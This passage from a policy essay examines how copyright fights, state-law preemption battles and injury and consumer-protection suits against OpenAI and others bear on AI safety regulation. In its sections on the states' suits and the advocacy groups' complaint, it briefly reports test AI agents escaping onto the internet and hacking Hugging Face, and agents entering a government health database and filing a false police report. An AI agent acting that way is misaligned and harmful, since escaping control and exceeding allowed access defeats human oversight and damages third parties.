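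This is the clearest example of distortion in either country, because a minister treated copyright law as a reason not to pass a safety law. The copyright argument may not have changed the outcome, since ministers who offer several reasons for not acting may simply not want to act. Narayan also cited Britain's lack of computing power, and Reynolds has since given a quite different reason for the same conclusion.

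### The ban on state AI laws

American creators had a state law to defend, Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act (ELVIS Act), passed in March 2024. It extended an older law, which protected people's names and likenesses from commercial use, to cover their voices. The act allows suits against anyone who publishes an unauthorised imitation and against companies that supply software made mainly for producing them. Record companies can sue on behalf of their artists. Tennessee's music industry supports more than 61,000 jobs, and the legislature passed the act unanimously.

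In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as a small part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters of the ban argued that developers could not follow fifty different sets of rules. The Senate's version required states to accept the ban if they wanted a share of new federal money for broadband. Either version threatened the ELVIS Act, along with any state law that made developers test their models or report incidents.

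Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the ban. At a hearing that month on AI imitations, where the country singer Martina McBride testified, Blackburn said Tennessee needed its protections until Congress passed a federal law to replace them. Her vote mattered because Democrats and their allies held 47 of the Senate's 100 seats and needed only four Republicans to remove the ban. Two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, had already criticised it.

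On 29 June Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the senator leading the effort to pass the ban. They cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws that protected children or people's names, voices and likenesses, but not if those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to attack the laws the compromise was supposed to save.

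Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the ban could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Two days earlier, the result had been in doubt. Once the compromise collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and other supporters of the ban presumably did the same because they had already lost.

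### An ally with a separate complaint

The compromise is more informative than the vote because it had no exemption for laws on testing advanced models or reporting accidents. If Cruz had accepted clearer wording, Blackburn might have saved the ELVIS Act and then voted to discourage other states from regulating dangerous AI. Musicians wanted protection from imitation, and the companies building the most capable models could agree to that without giving up much. Musicians are therefore an ally that legislators can satisfy without protecting safety laws, just as a developer can end a copyright dispute by paying.

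The deal's failure helped AI safety. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December. The ban might not have stopped either state, since a rich state could have given up the broadband money, but poorer states might have decided they could not afford to.

Child-safety groups probably did more than creators to defeat the ban. Since 2022, Blackburn had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors from certain harms. When she withdrew from the compromise, she said Congress should pass laws like that one, and a law on online privacy, before blocking the states. She did not make a copyright law a condition. Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, had campaigned against the ban and criticised the compromise.

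Many others opposed the ban for their own reasons. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors objected to losing power to the federal government. Conservative activists such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies. Some AI safety groups also campaigned against the ban.

The evidence suggests that creators helped defeat the ban, but the ban had so many other opponents that it might have failed without them. Creators gave Blackburn a local reason to object early, and her objection forced Cruz to negotiate. Her interest in child safety would probably have led her to the same position, though perhaps later.

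### The alliance in 2026

In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that combined these causes. For creators, it would declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. For safety campaigners, it would give developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, require the largest ones to plan for catastrophic risks, and set up a federal programme to evaluate their systems. This was much closer to a real alliance than the 2025 compromise, because both groups would have gained from the bill.

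The White House published its own framework two days later. The administration said it believed training on copyrighted work was lawful, but it wanted the courts to decide and asked Congress not to interfere. It supported new protections for children and against digital imitations of real people. It also wanted Congress to override state laws that burdened AI development and opposed creating a new regulator.

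By June the negotiations had moved back towards a trade like the one that failed in 2025. Stan (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that Blackburn was leading talks on a package that would block state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, an age verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, a federal law against unauthorised digital imitations. None of these measures would require anyone to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities.

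| Proposal | For creators | For children | For safety of advanced AI | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | State likeness laws exempt | State child-safety laws exempt | Nothing | Five-year ban, tied to broadband money |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Unlicensed training is not fair use; protection from imitations | Kids Online Safety Act | Duty of care, risk plans and federal evaluation | Overrides those on catastrophic risk and most on imitations |
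| White House framework, March 2026 | Protection from imitations; courts decide fair use | New protections | No new regulator | Overrides those that burden AI development |
| Talks reported in June 2026 | NO FAKES Act | Kids Online Safety Act and age verification | None reported | Three-year block |

Creators and children's advocates appear in every row of the table, while safety rules for advanced AI appear only in Blackburn's draft. By Stan's account, the June talks also left out her fair use provision. Without it, authors would have gained less than singers and actors, so offering protection to only some creators can divide them.

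Some proposals addressed advanced AI again without any obvious help from creators. A House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would also have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September senators were negotiating a stronger draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It too would have overridden state AI laws.

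Child-safety groups may get what they want from a different bill. The House passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety in the summer, according to Miller's *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026). If it becomes law, those groups will have less reason to hold out for a broader AI bill, although some would surely keep campaigning about chatbots.

The alliance is also losing its main sponsor. Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee in November and will leave the Senate (Motycka, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins governor’s race*). As governor, she will have even more reason to defend the ELVIS Act and much less influence over federal rules for advanced AI. By early December, Congress had passed neither her bill nor a ban on state AI laws.

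### How much did the lawsuits matter?

Most of the creators' influence on these laws came from lobbying. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act three months before the large record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio. Music publishers had sued Anthropic in Nashville the previous October, but over lyrics, which the act does not cover. A more likely cause of the act was a song imitating the voices of Drake and the Weeknd that spread online in April 2023 and alarmed the music industry.

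The timing was similar in Britain, where Getty's case against Stability AI came to trial in June 2025, days before Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Lords had already been arguing over Kidron's amendments for months. The suits may have made copyright more prominent in both countries, and the industries that sued were often the ones that lobbied. But musicians and publishers had enough money, famous supporters and friendly legislators to be heard without going to court.

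There is also little sign that copyright pushed safety off the agenda in Congress. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Congress passes few laws on any contested subject, so the lack of a federal safety law needs no special explanation.

The American suits may even have given legislators more room to work on safety, because politicians could let the courts handle the copyright question. The White House could tell Congress to leave fair use to the judges, and senators could discuss blocking unsafe models without first deciding what developers owe novelists. Another lawyer told Breese that Britain has no leading case on whether training infringes copyright. Parliament therefore had to deal with the dispute, and ministers then tied the safety bill to it.

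If that is right, copyright litigation can reduce the competition for legislators' time as well as add to it. But a comparison of two countries can't establish this, particularly when one depends on the other for its most advanced models. American politicians have also intervened in the copyright question rather than leave it entirely to judges. Blackburn's draft would have overruled judges on fair use, and the Justice Department later told Judge Stein that OpenAI should win.

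## Lawsuits that name the safety harm directly

Families and state officials have also sued AI developers under laws about injury and deception. To win, they must prove something much closer to a safety failure than copying a book or mishandling data. If lawsuits do more for safety when what must be proved is closer to a safety failure, these cases should achieve more than the copyright and privacy ones.

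### One wrongful death suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

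The parents allege that OpenAI had technology that could detect and stop dangerous conversations. They say it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it when people talked about self-harm. If that is true, copyright law gave OpenAI a reason to build a safeguard where it was needed less. But recognising a song lyric is also much easier than judging when a conversation about despair should end.

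In October 2025 the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards before Adam died. OpenAI replied in November that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 such cases, including the Raines', be coordinated so that the court could deal with shared evidence and legal questions together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Fifteen months after the Raines sued, whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible is still undecided (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

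The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* settled much sooner, partly because they only had to prove copying, for which the law sets statutory damages. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, and that the design caused a death to which other things may have contributed. Claims that closely fit the harm are often harder to prove, which is one reason people sue under laws such as copyright or privacy instead.

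The closer fit does change what the plaintiffs can ask to see. In another of the coordinated cases, the family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey alleges that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o model to market without meaningful safety testing. The family wants damages and a court order, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings such suits. OpenAI's test records are relevant to that claim but not to the copyright cases.

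A different group of suits could create a duty to report dangerous users. In April 2026, families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI for negligence. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If the families win, providers will have a strong reason to report similar threats. Providers might also have a reason to stop monitoring conversations, since a company that never reads them has no flagged account to explain in court. A judge could avoid this by treating a failure to monitor as negligent too, but that would conflict with the wiretap suits, which make monitoring risky.

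### The states' suits over safety promises

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 filed separately in their own state courts, but they used the same lawyers and many identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states support this charge by pointing to guardrails that users can easily get around, hurried testing, and a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

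The suits also cover dangers beyond ordinary chatbot use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The states cite this incident, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no other incident close to the one in July.

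Consumer protection law fits these complaints imperfectly, because it mostly forbids companies from misleading people about their products. A developer could comply by testing more, but promising less would be cheaper, so a rule against false safety claims could leave the product unchanged and the public with less information about it. The states, however, also want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

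Florida had sued in June, asking a court to declare the sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance and to restrict the collection of children's data (EPIC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Nine state courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. OpenAI's spokesman said the company would prefer policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That request is reasonable, but it could also be used to argue for a weak national rule.

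### Verdicts against social media companies

AI companies take the state suits seriously partly because similar ones have succeeded. *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* describes two verdicts from early 2026. A New Mexico jury held Meta liable for failing to protect users adequately from sexual predators, and a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had intentionally designed their platforms to be addictive. The plaintiffs challenged the platforms' designs instead of users' posts, which helped them get around Section 230. Section 230 probably gives even less protection to a company whose chatbot writes its own answers.

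In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children, ending a trial over teenage addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. The sum is roughly one month of its 2025 revenue. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably so that it would not bear the cost alone.

Plaintiffs with less direct injuries have done worse. A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

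### Did the suits change the chatbots?

Several design changes came soon after lawsuits, but reporters and politicians were pressing the companies at the same time.

| Date | Legal or political event | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages |
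| 29 September 2025 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | – |
| 28–29 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits | OpenAI begins using its age estimates |
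| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states | OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

The Raines' suit probably hastened the parental controls, since OpenAI promised them the day the parents sued. But the New York Times published a long article about Adam the same day. The suit and the publicity are hard to separate, because the parents used their son's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence for both.

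The evidence is weaker for Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, but it let teenagers continue open-ended chats for another year. When it announced a ban on these chats for teenagers, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Meta announced parental controls for its own AI characters the same month, although the best-known chatbot suits were against other companies. Publicity and political pressure can evidently produce such changes with little involvement from courts.

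Companies also act before anyone sues them. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for possible state investigations. The lawsuits most plausibly contributed by giving parents a public role and supplying evidence that reporters and senators could use. They probably made the changes happen sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

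It is also unclear how much safer the changes have made teenagers. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said some protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as intended. Critics across the political spectrum fear that age checks can lead to censorship (Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026)).

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk sued OpenAI under charity and contract law, though the dispute was partly about safety. He had helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and he claimed that it betrayed this mission by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). One question for the jurors was whether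 Sam Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)). They could have answered it without considering whether OpenAI's models were safe.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the company kept its new structure. Musk also owned a competing AI developer, so a victory might have helped that company more than it helped safety.

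The evidence from Musk's case, a dispute between OpenAI's founders, had more effect than the verdict. Florida's complaint against OpenAI over dangerous products quotes a 2017 internal note, "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The note appears to come from the journal of OpenAI's president, which Musk's case had made public.

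Charity law achieved more for safety through public officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure in October 2025. They obtained commitments that a safety committee under the non-profit could stop the release of a model, and that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Musk's suit was not necessary for this, though it may have strengthened their position by drawing attention to the restructuring.

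### Comparing how well the claims fit

The three questions about fit give different results for these cases.

| Case | Does the claim name the harm? | Does the remedy reach the conduct? | Does the changed conduct lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Yes: a death allegedly caused by the chatbot's design | It could: damages or an order to change the design | Probably for vulnerable users; little for catastrophe |
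| Eight states v. OpenAI | Partly: misleading claims about safety | Yes, if courts order safeguards | Probably for children; for rogue agents, only if testing improves |
| States v. Meta | Mostly: platforms that harm children | Yes: Meta agreed to new protections | Probably for young users of social media |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Partly: a broken promise about the mission | No: he sued too late | No |
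| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (copyright) | No: pirated books | Only the piracy | Hardly, apart from better records |
| Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT (privacy) | Partly: false answers and risks to children, among data complaints | Yes, within four weeks | A little: the first age check was easy to evade |

The injury suits do better than *Bartz* on the first question and could do better on the other two. Italy's privacy regulator changed ChatGPT faster than any of the private plaintiffs did, even though much of its complaint was about data, so the power to act quickly can matter as much as how closely a complaint matches the safety harm. None of the six cases does much about the most extreme risks.

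### Harm that has not happened yet

Courts mostly deal with injuries that somebody has already suffered, so a catastrophe that has not happened has no injured plaintiff. Four non-profit groups are testing this limit. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The groups claim they were injured because they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

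Even this suit needs a legal basis, and the groups are using California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of diverted resources in 2024, which may be why the groups chose a state court.

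They also rely on harm that has already occurred. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. These events make the danger less speculative but are much smaller than the catastrophe the groups want to prevent. A judge may hesitate to freeze five companies' research on the ground that four organisations had to rearrange their budgets. An order would also leave every other developer free to continue.

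The groups support their case with the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly. Executives who see such remarks used against them may speak less frankly about danger, much as developers became less willing to say where they got their books.

### Proposals to fill the gap

**Liability for extreme risk.** Ordinary damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear a lawsuit.

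The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe the same carelessness might have caused. For example, if carelessness caused $10 million of harm and had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion, the extra award would be $1 billion. The main objection is that nobody can measure such a chance reliably, so jurors would have to guess. The $1 billion award would also be 100 times the actual harm, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional.

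Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand safer practices. But Anthropic warned in a November 2026 securities filing, which Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. cite, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Compulsory insurance might therefore work only for moderate disasters.

A legislature could create a safe harbour that protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet specified safety standards. Developers would then know what to do before an accident, without a plaintiff having to establish the rule first. But standards go out of date, so a company could keep its protection by passing last year's tests while releasing a model with abilities those tests didn't cover. Wilf-Townsend suggests independent auditors as another option. They could help keep the checks current, though auditors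 paid by developers may be reluctant to fail them.

**Agency enforcement.** An agency can act without waiting for an injured plaintiff. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI and warned that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These officials had standing but had to rely on laws written for other purposes. An agency with its own AI safety law could demand tests directly. The main objection is that such an agency might lack expertise or give in to political and industry pressure. Wilf-Townsend favours more agency enforcement but expects the Supreme Court to make independent agencies harder to create.

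**Faster procedure.** Wilf-Townsend wants legislators to shorten the timetable for AI cases and judges to give more weight to speed. Early rulings would guide developers before they invested heavily in a practice that might be illegal. But judges would have less time to understand an unfamiliar technology, and with shorter discovery, plaintiffs might not find evidence of poor safety testing. Courts would also still have to dismiss claims from plaintiffs who lack standing.
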